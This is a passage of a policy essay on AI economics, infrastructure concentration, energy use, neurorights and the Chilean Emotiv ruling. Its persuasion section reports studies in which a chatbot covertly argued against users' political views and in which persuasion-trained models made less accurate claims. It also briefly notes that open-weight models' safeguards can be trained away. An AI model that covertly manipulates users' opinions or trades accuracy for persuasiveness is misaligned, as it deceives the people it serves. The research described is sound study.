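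Alaska's fund has lasted longer. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund and barred politicians from spending the principal. The fund now holds more than $80 billion, or over $100,000 for each resident, and since 1982 it has paid nearly everyone a yearly dividend. Jones and Marinescu, in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared Alaska with a weighted combination of other states that had followed a similar path before the dividend. The payments did not change the share of Alaskans with a job, but the share who worked part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. The dividend has usually been between $1,000 and $2,000, too little to live on, so we cannot tell from this how people would respond to a full income.

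The dividend has been less secure than the fund. Oil prices fell in 2014, and in 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for that year's payments. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the constitution protects the principal but that legislators must approve the dividend each year, like any other spending. Most of what the state now takes from the fund pays for schools, police and other services. The dividend was $1,000 in both 1982 and 2025, but by 2025 that amount bought less than a third as much. A fund for AI profits would need to protect the payment as well as the assets, though that would leave less money for services in a bad year.

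Politicians might also use a large fund to control companies. If it owned a quarter of every firm, the government could press managers to build factories in closely contested districts or hire its friends. An independent board could limit this by holding every listed company in proportion to its size and publishing how it votes its shares. But a completely passive fund would have no influence over how companies treat their workers, and John Paul II considered that influence part of the point of ownership. In a passage quoted by the Saint John Institute, he recommended "associating labour with the ownership of capital" through bodies with real independence from the state. Employee-owned firms come closest to this, but they put workers' jobs and savings at risk in the same company and give nothing to people who work elsewhere.

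Neither a national fund nor a national tax would do much for countries that import AI. If software from California replaces call-centre workers in Manila, the lost wages become profits in the United States, and a Philippine tax on capital would miss most of them. A Philippine fund could buy shares in the American companies, as Norway's fund has done around the world, but Norway had oil revenue to invest. Béliz wants Latin America to have a sovereign fund for AI, and notes that Brazil has the third-largest reserves of rare earths, which manufacturers need for advanced electronics. Royalties on those minerals could provide the fund's first money, as oil did in Alaska. Countries with neither minerals nor AI companies would need help from others, which no one is currently legally required to give.

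## Ownership of computing power, access to it and its energy use

Most countries use AI without owning any part of what produces it. Some of their income goes abroad as profits, and they depend on foreign suppliers, who can raise prices, withdraw a service or ignore a language that few customers speak.

According to Notre Dame Law School, the experts at the seminar discussed equitable access to AI, environmental sustainability and the ethical use of data, with particular attention to the most vulnerable. Nathan Gardels also warned about monopolies. The accounts of the seminar include no figures, such as a share of computing power for poor countries or a limit on electricity use. Equitable access and environmental sustainability conflict, at least on the surface, because AI uses more electricity when more people use it.

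### Who controls each layer

An AI service needs specialised chips, data centres to house them, electricity to run them, and data to train a model. Different companies dominate each of these areas.

| Layer | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| **Chips** | Nvidia designs most of them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells |
| **Data centres** | Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 60% of the world market for cloud computing in 2025. Chinese companies lead in China |
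| **Electricity** | Thousands of utilities and grid operators, most with little competition in their own area |
| **Data** | Anyone can collect much of the public web, but companies such as Google and Meta hold far more private data than their rivals |
| **Models** | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have the strongest. Chinese developers publish the best models that anyone can download |

Regulators often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of a market and adding up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American regulators consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The market for the most advanced chipmaking machines scores 10,000 because ASML is the only supplier. In AI chips, Nvidia's share of sales, cautiously estimated at 60%, contributes 3,600 by itself. In cloud computing, Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 29%, 20% and 13% in 2025, which together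 contribute only about 1,400. A market divided equally among five developers of leading models would score 2,000.

Whether AI is a monopoly depends on the part of the industry. Coniglio (2026), in *The Vatican's "AI Monopolies" Talk Risks Encouraging Bad Tech Policy*, objects to the encyclical's language about economic power and calls the AI market "highly competitive". That is fair for models, whose developers keep overtaking one another and cutting prices, but not for the chips they all need. Social Europe's *Democracy, Control, or Competitiveness* argues instead that the leaders' advantages reinforce themselves until new companies are very unlikely to be able to enter. DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded in 2023, is a partial counterexample. It came close to the best American models within two years, but the hedge fund behind it had already bought thousands of Nvidia chips.

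The layers also overlap. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it. Amazon and Google have both invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, which rents computing power from them. A developer that appears to compete with the cloud companies may therefore also be their customer and partly owned by them.

Computing power is also concentrated in a few countries. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it could identify, and China about 15%. Researchers at Oxford found that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI.

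### Gardels on technological sovereignty

According to the Berggruen Institute's summary of his talk at the seminar, Gardels counted computing capacity, knowledge systems and regulation as infrastructure, and wanted governments to protect democratic accountability and cultural diversity in how they run it. He opposed arrangements that reinforce "technological monopolies or geopolitical fragmentation".

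It is hard to avoid both monopoly and fragmentation. The obvious way to escape a foreign monopoly is to build a national alternative, but if every country did so, there would be many small, expensive systems that might not work together. This is presumably why Gardels wanted new global frameworks, though the summary does not describe one.

Dependence on foreign technology carries risks. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, and the Associated Press later reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole, but the court decided that autumn to move to European software. Access to chips is also vulnerable. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped how many advanced chips most countries could import,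 including all of Latin America. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before it took effect. Latin American governments had little say in either decision.

No country is fully sovereign in this sense. The United States needs Taiwanese chip factories and Dutch chipmaking machines. China has spent more than any other country on replacing foreign chips and still wants Nvidia's. A small country could set the more modest goal of keeping essential services running if a supplier leaves. It would store copies of its data at home, keep a model that its own engineers can run, and avoid buying everything from one company. That costs more than relying on the cheapest supplier.

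Sovereignty also does not guarantee the accountability that Gardels wanted. A government that owns its data centres can use them to watch its citizens, and it may sometimes find a foreign supplier harder to pressure. Social Europe argues that no major power has combined democratic accountability, public control of infrastructure and competitiveness. The United States has competitive companies but little public control over them, and China has more public control but no democratic accountability.

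### Access for users and access for builders

"Fair access" can mean being able to use AI or being able to build it, and the two call for different policies. A farmer who wants advice about a crop disease needs a phone, a connection, electricity to charge the phone, and a model that understands the farmer's language, but the data centre can be on another continent. A university that wants to build that model needs chips, or the money to rent them.

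Many people lack even the basic access needed to use AI. The UN's telecommunications agency estimated that 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025, and about 670 million had no electricity in 2023. A power line and a cheap data plan would help them more than a subsidised supercomputer. The World Bank's *La promesa de la inteligencia artificial* (2026) calls AI a historic opportunity for the 6.5 billion people in low- and middle-income countries, who could use it on problems that have gone unsolved for decades, but it also identifies obstacles to using it widely and well.

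Yet people who can only use AI have no influence over what others build. If a company in California decides that Quechua is not worth the expense, its eight million or so speakers in the Andes can do little about it. Paola Ricaurte, a researcher at the Mexican university Tec de Monterrey, wants investment in community projects and infrastructure and says that AI "should be a public good". Leo XIV's claim that God meant algorithms and data, too, for everyone seems to require more than a right to use AI as a customer.

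### Data, privacy and languages

Developers train models mostly on text from the web. In Common Crawl, a free archive that many of them use, more than 40% of pages are in English. Less than 5% are in Spanish, although Spanish has roughly 500 million native speakers, and Indigenous languages hardly appear.

The imbalance affects prices as well as quality. A model splits text into pieces called tokens, and companies usually charge by the token. Developers choose the tokens to suit the most common text, so a sentence in a rare language breaks into more of them. Petrov and colleagues found in 2023 that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Newer models have narrowed the gap, but where it remains, speakers of rare languages get worse answers and pay more for them, though they are often poorer.

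More data would help, but it is often hard to get. The Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (2025), a yearly assessment of the region's readiness for AI, found that Latin America produces plenty of data, but much of it is unavailable to AI developers. Countries also govern data differently, so developers can't easily combine, say, Peruvian and Bolivian health records.

The seminar's concern for the vulnerable is a reason both to share hospital records and to withhold them. If hospitals release records freely, local developers can build better medical software, but so can foreign companies, and patients may lose their privacy. Removing names is often not enough, because a birth date, a postcode and a rare diagnosis may identify someone. If hospitals release nothing, patients keep their privacy but get software trained on other populations. As a compromise, hospitals can keep the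 records and run approved researchers' programs on them, releasing only the results.

Communities can also set their own terms for the use of their data. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading aloud and collected more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. It used the recordings to build speech recognition for the language and wrote a licence that requires projects using the data to benefit Māori people. This is close to the Catholic idea of subsidiarity, since a small group did the work well itself. The project succeeded partly because the speakers trusted the broadcaster, and a ministry or a multinational might not be able to earn the same trust.

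### Competition law

Competition law is the usual remedy for monopoly, and Acemoglu recommends enforcing it alongside public investment in AI that serves people. Competition law can work quickly when regulators stop a merger. In 2022, Nvidia gave up its planned purchase of Arm, whose chip designs are in nearly every smartphone, after American and European regulators challenged the deal.

Undoing an existing monopoly takes much longer. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020. A judge found in 2024 that Google had broken the law, and in September 2025 ordered it to share some data with competitors but not to sell its Chrome browser. By then AI chatbots had started to compete with search, which was one reason the judge was lenient.

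Lower chip prices would also leave most of the access problem unsolved. Suppose a data centre costs 100, of which 50 goes on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's gross profit is about three-quarters of its revenue, or about 37 of that 50. Even if competition removed all of that profit, leaving nothing to pay for research, the data centre would still cost about 63. That is probably too much for a university that couldn't afford the original price.

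More competition may also make AI less safe. Breaking one leading developer into three would create more rivals with a reason to race each other, and a treaty would have to restrain more companies.

### Public computing

Governments can buy chips themselves and lend them out. The European Union and Germany paid about €500 million for JUPITER, a supercomputer near Cologne that opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. India more cheaply subsidises computing time on privately owned chips, at an average price of roughly 75 US cents an hour.

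A small project that needs 64 chips for four weeks uses about 43,000 chip-hours. That costs about $108,000 at a commercial price of $2.50 an hour, and about $32,000 at the Indian price. Many university departments could afford $32,000 but not $108,000.

Public machines are too small to compete with those of the leading companies, though. By the time JUPITER opened, Elon Musk's xAI had a cluster with about 200,000 chips. A government could spend tens of billions to catch up and find its machine outdated within a few years, so public computing makes more sense for research, local languages and independent safety tests than for building a rival to ChatGPT.

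Someone must also decide who gets the computing hours, and a committee may favour well-known universities or companies with connections in the ministry. A farmers' cooperative, which the seminar's participants would presumably want to help, may not know how to apply. Publishing the allocations and reserving some hours for first-time users would help. Public ownership also does little for sovereignty as long as the chips come from one American company.

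### Regional pooling

Most countries are too small to keep a large computer busy. Suppose three countries each buy 1,000 chips and use them 40% of the time, because each country's researchers need them before the same deadlines and leave them idle in between. The 3,000 chips together do as much work as 1,200 running constantly. If the countries' busy periods differ, they could share a machine with 1,500 chips, which would do the same work at 80% use for half the purchase price.

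Countries have shared expensive equipment for decades at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Its members pay roughly in proportion to national income, and no single member could easily have built its accelerators. But CERN's results are public and have little commercial value at first, so members have less to fight over. A shared AI computer could help one country's companies beat another's. The host country would also have the jobs, the tax revenue and physical control of the machine, and the other members would have to trust the host.

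In February 2026 Chile's national AI centre released Latam-GPT, a model it developed with institutions across Latin America and trained on local material. The project reportedly cost about $550,000. Its developers saved money by starting from a model that Meta had published, and they trained the first version on Amazon's cloud. They successfully pooled knowledge and data but still relied on American companies for the chips, the data centres and the starting model.

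### Open-weight models

Latam-GPT was possible because Meta had published its model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to produce answers. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, adapt it to a new language and keep private data on their own machines. The developer cannot take back a downloaded copy. For a country worried about losing a service, this is a big advantage over renting a model from abroad.

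The hardware needed to run a large open-weight model is expensive but within reach of many institutions. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes, enough for the model and its working data. Such a server cost roughly $300,000 in 2025. A ministry could afford one, though it would need many more to serve a whole country.

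Users of open-weight models still depend on the developers, who can stop releasing new ones and leave users with a model that becomes outdated. The best open-weight models now come from China, and some of them avoid or distort subjects that the Chinese government censors. A skilled team can train some of this out, but only if it knows what to look for. Most developers also don't publish their training data, so users can't check whose text was used.

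The most serious objection is about safety. If a company finds that its model helps people make weapons, it can change the version on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded. Users can also remove a model's safeguards with a little extra training. These problems matter far more for a model that could design a pathogen than for one that translates Quechua. A reasonable rule would let developers publish most models but require outside tests before they release the most capable ones.

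For a middle-income country, open-weight models running on shared regional hardware seem the best place to start, because they are available now and cost millions rather than billions. Competition law matters more for chips and cloud services, but only the United States, the EU and a few others have enough power over the companies that supply them to enforce it. Either approach still needs public money, because neither makes computing cheap enough for the poorest users.

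### The Latin American network

The Latin American AI Network for Integral Human Development, the seminar's one institutional result, could in principle take up this work. Notre Dame Law School announced that the network's member institutions would meet to exchange knowledge and would encourage participation from across the region.

The announcement names no members, budget or source of funding. No activity by the network since October 2025 has come to light. It may be working privately, and a year is a short time for universities to reach agreement. But Gustavo Béliz, who helped to organise the seminar and would have been an obvious person to promote the network, does not mention it in Fundación Pablo VI's *Es fundamental un juramento hipocrático para los ingenieros y los programadores*, published in May 2026. He talks about the region's dependence on American and Chinese infrastructure,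 and about Spain as an ally in developing "green algorithms" that would use wind and solar power.

Other groups have also worked on these subjects. The *Atlas of Artificial Intelligence for Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025), from the UN's development agency (UNDP), had mapped the region's position, its successful projects and its policy options four months before the seminar. In November 2025, UNDP and CAF, a regional development bank, held a meeting in Montevideo on digital governance. UNDP (2026) describes the meeting as part of an effort to turn discussion into recommendations that governments can use. A regional position paper from Globethics (2026) lists declarations on AI ethics that ministers signed in Santiago, Montevideo and Santo Domingo between 2023 and 2026.

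The Church also has parallel efforts. In a 100-page document published in May 2025, the Latin American bishops' council asked Catholic universities to study AI's effects on society and proposed ways to include the poor, according to SIR's *CELAM*. Exaudi's *Where is Artificial Intelligence Leading Us?* (2026) reports that the council's training centre and the Pontifical Commission for Latin America were among the bodies that opened a debate on AI across the continent in June 2026.

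Latin America accounts for about 6% of the world's economic output but well under 2% of its spending on AI. It mainly lacks money and equipment, so another forum for discussion would add little. Catholic universities run hospitals, schools and archives in nearly every country in the region. A network of them could agree on common rules for sharing health data, or record speech in indigenous languages as Te Hiku Media did for Māori. Neither project would need a supercomputer, and people outside the network could use the results of both.

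### How much electricity and water data centres use

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, estimated in April 2025 that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of global consumption. It expected them to use about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, slightly more than Japan uses today. These figures cover everything data centres do, including email and video, but AI accounts for much of the growth. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, estimated that data centres in the United States used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity, and projected that their share would reach 6.7% to 12% by 2028.

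The local effects of data centres can be larger than world averages suggest. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024. The official market monitor for the grid region that runs from New Jersey to parts of Illinois estimated that existing and expected data centres had added $9.3 billion to the cost of securing enough generating capacity for the year from June 2025. Utilities pass much of that cost on to households, including those that never use AI.

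Water figures are much less reliable. The IEA estimated that data centres worldwide consume about 560 billion litres a year, including the water used by the power stations that supply them. Lawrence Berkeley's figure for American data centres alone is higher, at about 66 billion litres for cooling and 800 billion for generating their electricity, so the two estimates must have been calculated differently. Lawrence Berkeley includes evaporation from the reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams, which probably explains much of the gap. The cooling figure is more useful for a town that shares its water supply with a data centre.

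A data centre can often save water by using more electricity, because dry cooling needs more power for fans and chillers than evaporative cooling does. Google planned a water-cooled data centre in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, during a long drought. Residents objected, a Chilean environmental court partly withdrew the permit in 2024, and Google said it would start again with an air-cooled design. Air cooling was probably the right choice for a dry place, but water cooling might do less harm in a rainy region with coal-fired power stations.

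### The ballot measures of November 2026

In November 2026, American voters decided local ballot measures on whether to accept the construction of data centres nearby. Opponents commonly object to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution.

This appears to be an example of subsidiarity. Residents live with the noise, the diesel generators and the demand for water, and they know more about their wells than a regulator in Washington does. The votes also gave them some power over companies worth trillions of dollars, which few national governments have achieved.

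But local votes reflect only local interests. A patient in another state who benefits from medical AI has no vote in the town that hosts the data centre. And a company that loses a vote in one town can build elsewhere, perhaps in a poorer town that needs the tax revenue or a country where residents can't vote on data centres. If rich communities refuse them but keep using AI, they shift the burden to other communities without reducing it.

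Higher authorities can change the terms on which data centres are built without overruling the towns. In July 2025 Ohio's regulators decided that large new data centres must pay for at least 85% of the electricity they ask for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Proposed projects at the utility that had requested the rule then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Developers had apparently been reserving far more power than they expected to need, and other customers would have had to help pay for the unused power lines. States could also make companies disclose water use before a vote, since residents often have to decide without this information.

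### Whether efficiency resolves the conflict

Engineers keep reducing the energy each task needs. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini model used 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as a microwave uses in one second, and that the figure had fallen 33-fold in a year. Yet Google's data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023.

Total energy use is the number of tasks multiplied by the energy per task. If the energy per task halves and people use AI 50% more, total use falls by a quarter. If they use it three times as much, total use rises by half. The economist William Stanley Jevons described the second outcome for coal in 1865. Britain burned more coal as its steam engines improved, because people found new uses for the cheaper power.

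Efficiency gains in data centres can offset growth in computing for years at a time, but this is not guaranteed, and at present they do not. Masanet and colleagues found in 2020 that computing in the world's data centres had grown by 550% between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose by only 6%. Companies had moved from half-empty server rooms to large, well-run ones, a saving they could make only once. Consumption then rose sharply, and American data centres used more than twice as much electricity in 2023 as in 2018.

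Basic access to AI nonetheless conflicts less with limiting energy use than it may seem, since the poor could probably have text-based AI for very little electricity. If all 2.2 billion people who are offline got a connection and each made ten text requests a day, at 0.24 watt-hours per request, they would use about 1.9 terawatt-hours a year, less than half a percent of what data centres used in 2024. This estimate leaves out phones, networks and the energy for training models.

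An AI agent that works on a task for hours, or a program that makes video, can use hundreds of times as much energy as a short text answer. If the same people each used 100 times as much energy, they would need about 193 terawatt-hours in total, nearly half of the 2024 total. People in rich countries are already moving towards these heavier uses, and it would be hard to tell everyone else to keep to short questions.

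AI may also save energy elsewhere. The IEA estimated that wide use of existing AI applications, for example to run factories and buildings more efficiently, could cut carbon emissions by about 1.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, several times what it expected data centres to emit. But it found no existing trend that would ensure such wide use. Cheaper factory output could also increase demand.

A government that wants both wider access and lower consumption can't rely on engineers alone. It could charge data centres the full cost of their power, water and pollution, which would discourage wasteful uses more than useful ones, and spend some of the revenue on connections for people who have none. The price of a short text answer would barely change, but a company running thousands of agents around the clock would have a reason to run only those it needed.

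## Manipulation, public debate and rights over the mind

AI might impair people's judgement even if everyone had access to it. Seminar participants called for "neuro-rights", which PC Gamer, relying on Vatican News, describes as protection from invasive technologies such as Elon Musk's brain chip. O. Carter Snead and Paul Scherz, a theologian at Notre Dame, spoke on the seminar's "cognitive integrity" panel.

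These terms cover two different dangers: a device might record or stimulate someone's brain, or ordinary software, such as a chatbot or a news feed, might steer people's opinions without contact with their brains. Zhukoff (2026), in *Chile’s 2021 constitutional neurorights amendment*, classes both as neurotechnology, including online platforms that predict people's mental states from their behaviour. Lawmakers still need separate rules for each, because a ban on selling brain recordings would not address deceptive chatbots.

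### What brain data can reveal

Consumer headsets use electroencephalography (EEG), in which electrodes on the scalp pick up the combined electrical activity of huge numbers of brain cells. The skull blurs the signal, and blinking or clenching the jaw adds noise. EEG can show fairly reliably whether someone is asleep or having a seizure, and roughly whether they are drowsy, but it is poor at reading words. In 2025 Lévy and colleagues, at Meta, recorded 35 volunteers while they typed and tried to work out the text from their brain activity. The software got about two-thirds of the characters wrong with EEG and about a third wrong with a magnetic scanner, which is far too big to wear.

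Even a cheap headset that records brain activity can reveal private information. The brain responds in a characteristic way about 300 milliseconds after a person sees something significant to them. In 2012 Martinovic and colleagues showed volunteers pictures of bank cards, numbers and faces while they wore a headset made by the American company Emotiv. The recordings reduced the researchers' uncertainty about facts such as the volunteer's bank by roughly 15% to 40%, compared with random guessing. With four equally likely banks, a 25% reduction is like narrowing the choice to just under three. This is a limited gain, but it could help a thief who had many victims to try.

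Hospital scanners reveal more. In 2023 Tang and colleagues trained software on MRI scans of three people, taken while each listened to 16 hours of stories. The software could then use a person's brain activity to reproduce the gist of a story they had not heard before. But it failed when the person deliberately thought about something else, and software trained on one person worked badly on another. By 2025 Tang and Huth had reduced the training needed for a new person to about an hour, so the need for lengthy cooperation may soon stop protecting people.

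Implants produce the most revealing recordings. Kunz and colleagues (2025) worked with four people with severe paralysis who had electrodes in the part of the brain that controls speech. When the participants imagined saying sentences, software identified the words from a vocabulary of 125,000 with up to 74% accuracy. It could also pick up some numbers when they counted silently, even though nobody had asked them to communicate those numbers. The researchers therefore added a password that users think of to switch the software on.

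Such implants could let people speak who otherwise can't, so a right that kept all technology out of the brain would hurt the patients who need it most. It would also deny patients devices that alter brain activity. Deep brain stimulation, which acts on the brain more precisely than any consumer headset can, relieves the tremors of Parkinson's disease, though it occasionally makes patients impulsive or manic.

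### Chile's amendment and the Emotiv case

Chile was the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. According to Zhukoff, the amendment came from a collaboration between Guido Girardi, then a senator, and an international network led by Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist at Columbia University. Since October 2021 the constitution has required scientific and technological development to serve people and respect their physical and mental integrity. It also requires legislators to give special protection to brain activity and information that comes from it.

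Girardi soon tested it. In March 2022 he received an Insight headset that he had bought from Emotiv's website. He accepted the company's terms when he opened an account and again when he linked the headset to it. Emotiv stored his brain recordings on its servers, and he could not export them because he had chosen the free licence. He sued, arguing that Emotiv might sell or reuse the data or lose it to hackers, and that it kept brain data for research even after a user closed the account. He wanted the company to delete his data and to stop selling the headset in Chile until it changed its privacy policy.

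Emotiv replied that Girardi had expressly consented and could have withdrawn his consent at any time. It said the risks he listed were hypothetical and would apply to any online service that handles personal data. It also said that it had anonymized the research data, which under Chilean law made them statistics and no longer personal data.

The Supreme Court of Chile (2023) overturned a lower court's decision and ruled for Girardi on 9 August. It rejected the argument about anonymous data because Chilean law requires scientists to get specific consent from human subjects who know the purpose of the research. Customers do not give that consent by accepting a device's terms. The court also held that the authorities must examine this kind of technology before a company may sell it. It found that Emotiv had violated Girardi's rights to mental and physical integrity and to privacy.

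Girardi won less than he had asked for. The court ordered Emotiv to delete his data but left the health and customs authorities to decide what to do about the headset. It did not itself suspend sales or order a new privacy policy.

According to Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone*, the health authority concluded in 2024 that Insight was not a medical device, because Emotiv sold it for research and personal use and not for diagnosis or treatment. The court had demanded an official review, but the obvious agency to carry it out had little power to act because it did not ordinarily regulate such products.

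The scope of the protection is also unclear. Emotiv's software turns recordings into performance scores. If an employer deleted the recording and kept only a worker's concentration score, the score would presumably still be information that comes from brain activity. But no law assigns an agency to supervise its use. A bill to fill in such details had passed the Senate and was still before the Chamber of Deputies in April 2026.

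### Whether the brain needs rights of its own

Many legal scholars doubt that Chile needed the amendment. *Neurorights*, an article comparing legal reforms in the global south, describes a dispute between those who see the amendment as a model and those who think existing rights to privacy, mental integrity and data protection could provide some of the same protection. The Emotiv ruling gives the doubters some support, because the court might well have ordered the deletion without the amendment. It relied on a 2006 law to settle the question of research data, and it also based its ruling on the headset's lack of a customs certificate.

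Legislators could also deal with brain data by amending ordinary privacy law. Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino (2024), in *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity*, discuss whether brain recordings are personal data and whether they belong in a special category, as health records do. In 2024, California added neural data to the list of sensitive information in its privacy law.

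In reply, supporters of new rights can cite Stanford Law School's point that the amendment gives information derived from the brain a constitutional status that ordinary privacy law does not. This makes the protection harder for a later government to remove. They can also argue that privacy law regulates information, whereas a device that stimulated the brain could change someone's mood without collecting any. Brain data can also reveal responses that people can't control, such as recognising a face, whereas they can choose what to type into a search engine.

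Companies' behaviour suggests the existing rules are not working well. In 2024 the Neurorights Foundation, which Yuste co-founded, reviewed the policies of 30 companies that sold neurotechnology to consumers. It found that 29 of them appeared to have access to users' brain data with no meaningful limits. The foundation campaigns for new rights, so it isn't neutral. Its finding could equally mean that governments need to enforce existing privacy laws rather than create new rights.

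The campaign has also grown to include very different demands. *Cognitive frontiers*, an article on the global governance of neurotechnology, lists mental privacy, mental integrity and cognitive liberty (roughly, control over one's own mind), along with rights to identity, agency, protection from algorithmic bias and fair access to mental enhancement. A government can respect mental privacy by restricting what companies do, but fair access to enhancement might require it to buy devices for people. Someone could support one and oppose the other. Yuste told Spichak (2025), in *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights*, that some of the criticism was "poorly informed".

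UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025, less than a month after the seminar. It is a global standard but does not bind governments. It covers brain data, as well as other measurements, such as eye movements, when software uses them to infer mental states. It advises against using neurotechnology on children except for treatment, and warns employers against using it to monitor productivity. UNESCO wants employers to get workers' explicit consent, but workers who could lose their jobs by refusing are not really free to refuse. A ban on most uses at work would protect employees better, perhaps with exceptions for jobs such as driving trains, where a drowsy worker could kill people.

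For now, the lack of a regulator is a bigger practical problem than the lack of a right. Chile has the right but still has no agency with clear power over headsets that aren't medical devices. Giving the state too much authority here is also dangerous. Zhukoff interprets the amendment as a claim to national control over the "cognitive domain" and warns that governments could use such a claim to justify controlling their own citizens' thinking.

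### Open and hidden persuasion

A chatbot can change people's minds without any brain data. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. The donations were real money, which makes that result stronger than one based on survey answers.

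*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people.

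The difference cannot be attributed to secrecy alone, because the open chatbot could devote a whole conversation to the policy, while the covert one had to wait for the subject to arise and could not press too hard without making its purpose obvious. Still, a company trying to change its users' politics secretly would face the same problem. The result is reassuring about one policy over two months, but less so about years of use or about subjects on which people have no opinion yet.

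Small effects can also matter in a close vote. If 1 in every 100 voters switched from yes to no, a referendum that would have passed by 50.5% to 49.5% would fail by the same margin. For that to happen, nearly all voters would have to use chatbots that pushed in the same direction, which is more likely if one company dominates the market.

Open persuasion is not necessarily honest. In an earlier study from 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 AI models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The models persuaded people mainly by packing their answers with factual claims. Training a model to be persuasive made it up to 51% more persuasive, while tailoring the argument to the individual helped much less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. If truth is a common good, as Leo XIV holds in the 2026 encyclical, this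 is a problem for everyone, not only for the people who were misled.

The same persuasive ability can also correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that a conversation with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory of their choice by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. A law against persuasive AI would therefore stop some valuable uses as well as harmful ones.

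Telling people they are dealing with a machine may not help much. In 2025 Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages about public policy and varied the label. People generally believed the label when it said AI had written the message, but it didn't make the message less persuasive. A label might be more useful if it revealed who had paid for the argument and what they wanted.

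The EU's AI Act goes further than labels and bans systems that use subliminal, deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes them significant harm. The covert chatbot in the experiment was deceptive. But it is hard to say whether someone suffers significant harm by changing their mind about an economic policy, and the harm to a democracy from millions of such changes would be difficult to prove in any one case.

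Feeds influence people through the posts they show, but the evidence on their effects is mixed. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a feed of the newest posts instead of the usual algorithmic one. After three months, those users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes had not detectably changed. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the posts that about 1,250 X users saw over ten days in 2024. Showing less of the most hostile political content made people feel about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and showing more of it made them about 2 points colder. These small changes came from altering one kind of content, so a platform's overall design may matter less than which content it rewards.

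### Snead and Scherz on what people need

Persuasion experiments measure how far opinions move, but they can't establish which kinds of influence are wrong. The panel's two Notre Dame speakers had each developed a view of the human person that offers an answer.

Snead's book *What It Means to Be Human* (2020) is about abortion, fertility treatment and end-of-life care. He argues that American law on these subjects treats people mainly as individual wills, who choose their own goals and owe others only what they have agreed to. He calls this view "expressive individualism" and objects that it ignores the body. People start life as infants, get ill and grow old, and they survive because others look after them without expecting to be repaid. In families and friendships, they learn to do the same for others. He wants the law to support those relationships and protect people when they are most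 dependent, as well as respect their choices.

At the seminar Snead proposed this as a framework for AI. It gives a reason not to rely too heavily on consent, which was Emotiv's main defence. A lonely 14-year-old who talks to a chatbot every evening has also chosen to do so, but the chatbot never falls ill or needs a favour, so the teenager gets attention without learning to look after anyone. Under Snead's argument, this would be a loss even if the teenager enjoyed every conversation and kept all their data private.

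Some evidence supports this worry. Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 adults who used a chatbot for four weeks and found that those who used it more were lonelier and spent less time with other people. Loneliness may have led them to use it more, so the study can't show that heavy use caused either outcome. For someone who is housebound, the realistic alternative to a chatbot may be no company at all. Snead's framework explains why human company matters, but a regulator would still need evidence about whether a product replaces it.

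The framework is also hard to reconcile with some neuro-rights. Cognitive liberty is close to the idea of a self-governing will that Snead criticises. And if people think and feel as whole bodies, there is no obvious reason for the law to protect recordings of the brain more strictly than recordings of the face or heartbeat.

Scherz is more concerned with prediction. In *Tomorrow's Troubles* (2022), he describes how institutions use past data to estimate what people are likely to do, then change those people's surroundings so that they act differently. His main objection is that predictive models don't engage a person's reason and free will. He also objects on religious grounds that constantly calculating risks makes people anxious and encourages them to seek total security through their own efforts, when Christians should rely on God. He wants Christians to use experience and their tradition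 to work out what to do in the present. This ability is traditionally called prudence, the virtue of judging well in particular situations, which people acquire by practice.

A reader who doesn't share Scherz's faith can still accept the point about reasons. An open chatbot gives its user an argument to examine, while a feed that predicts which post will keep someone scrolling gives none. By this standard, the feed could be more objectionable even if it changed fewer opinions. A chatbot that invented its evidence would also fail this standard, since people can't reason properly from false claims they have no cause to doubt.

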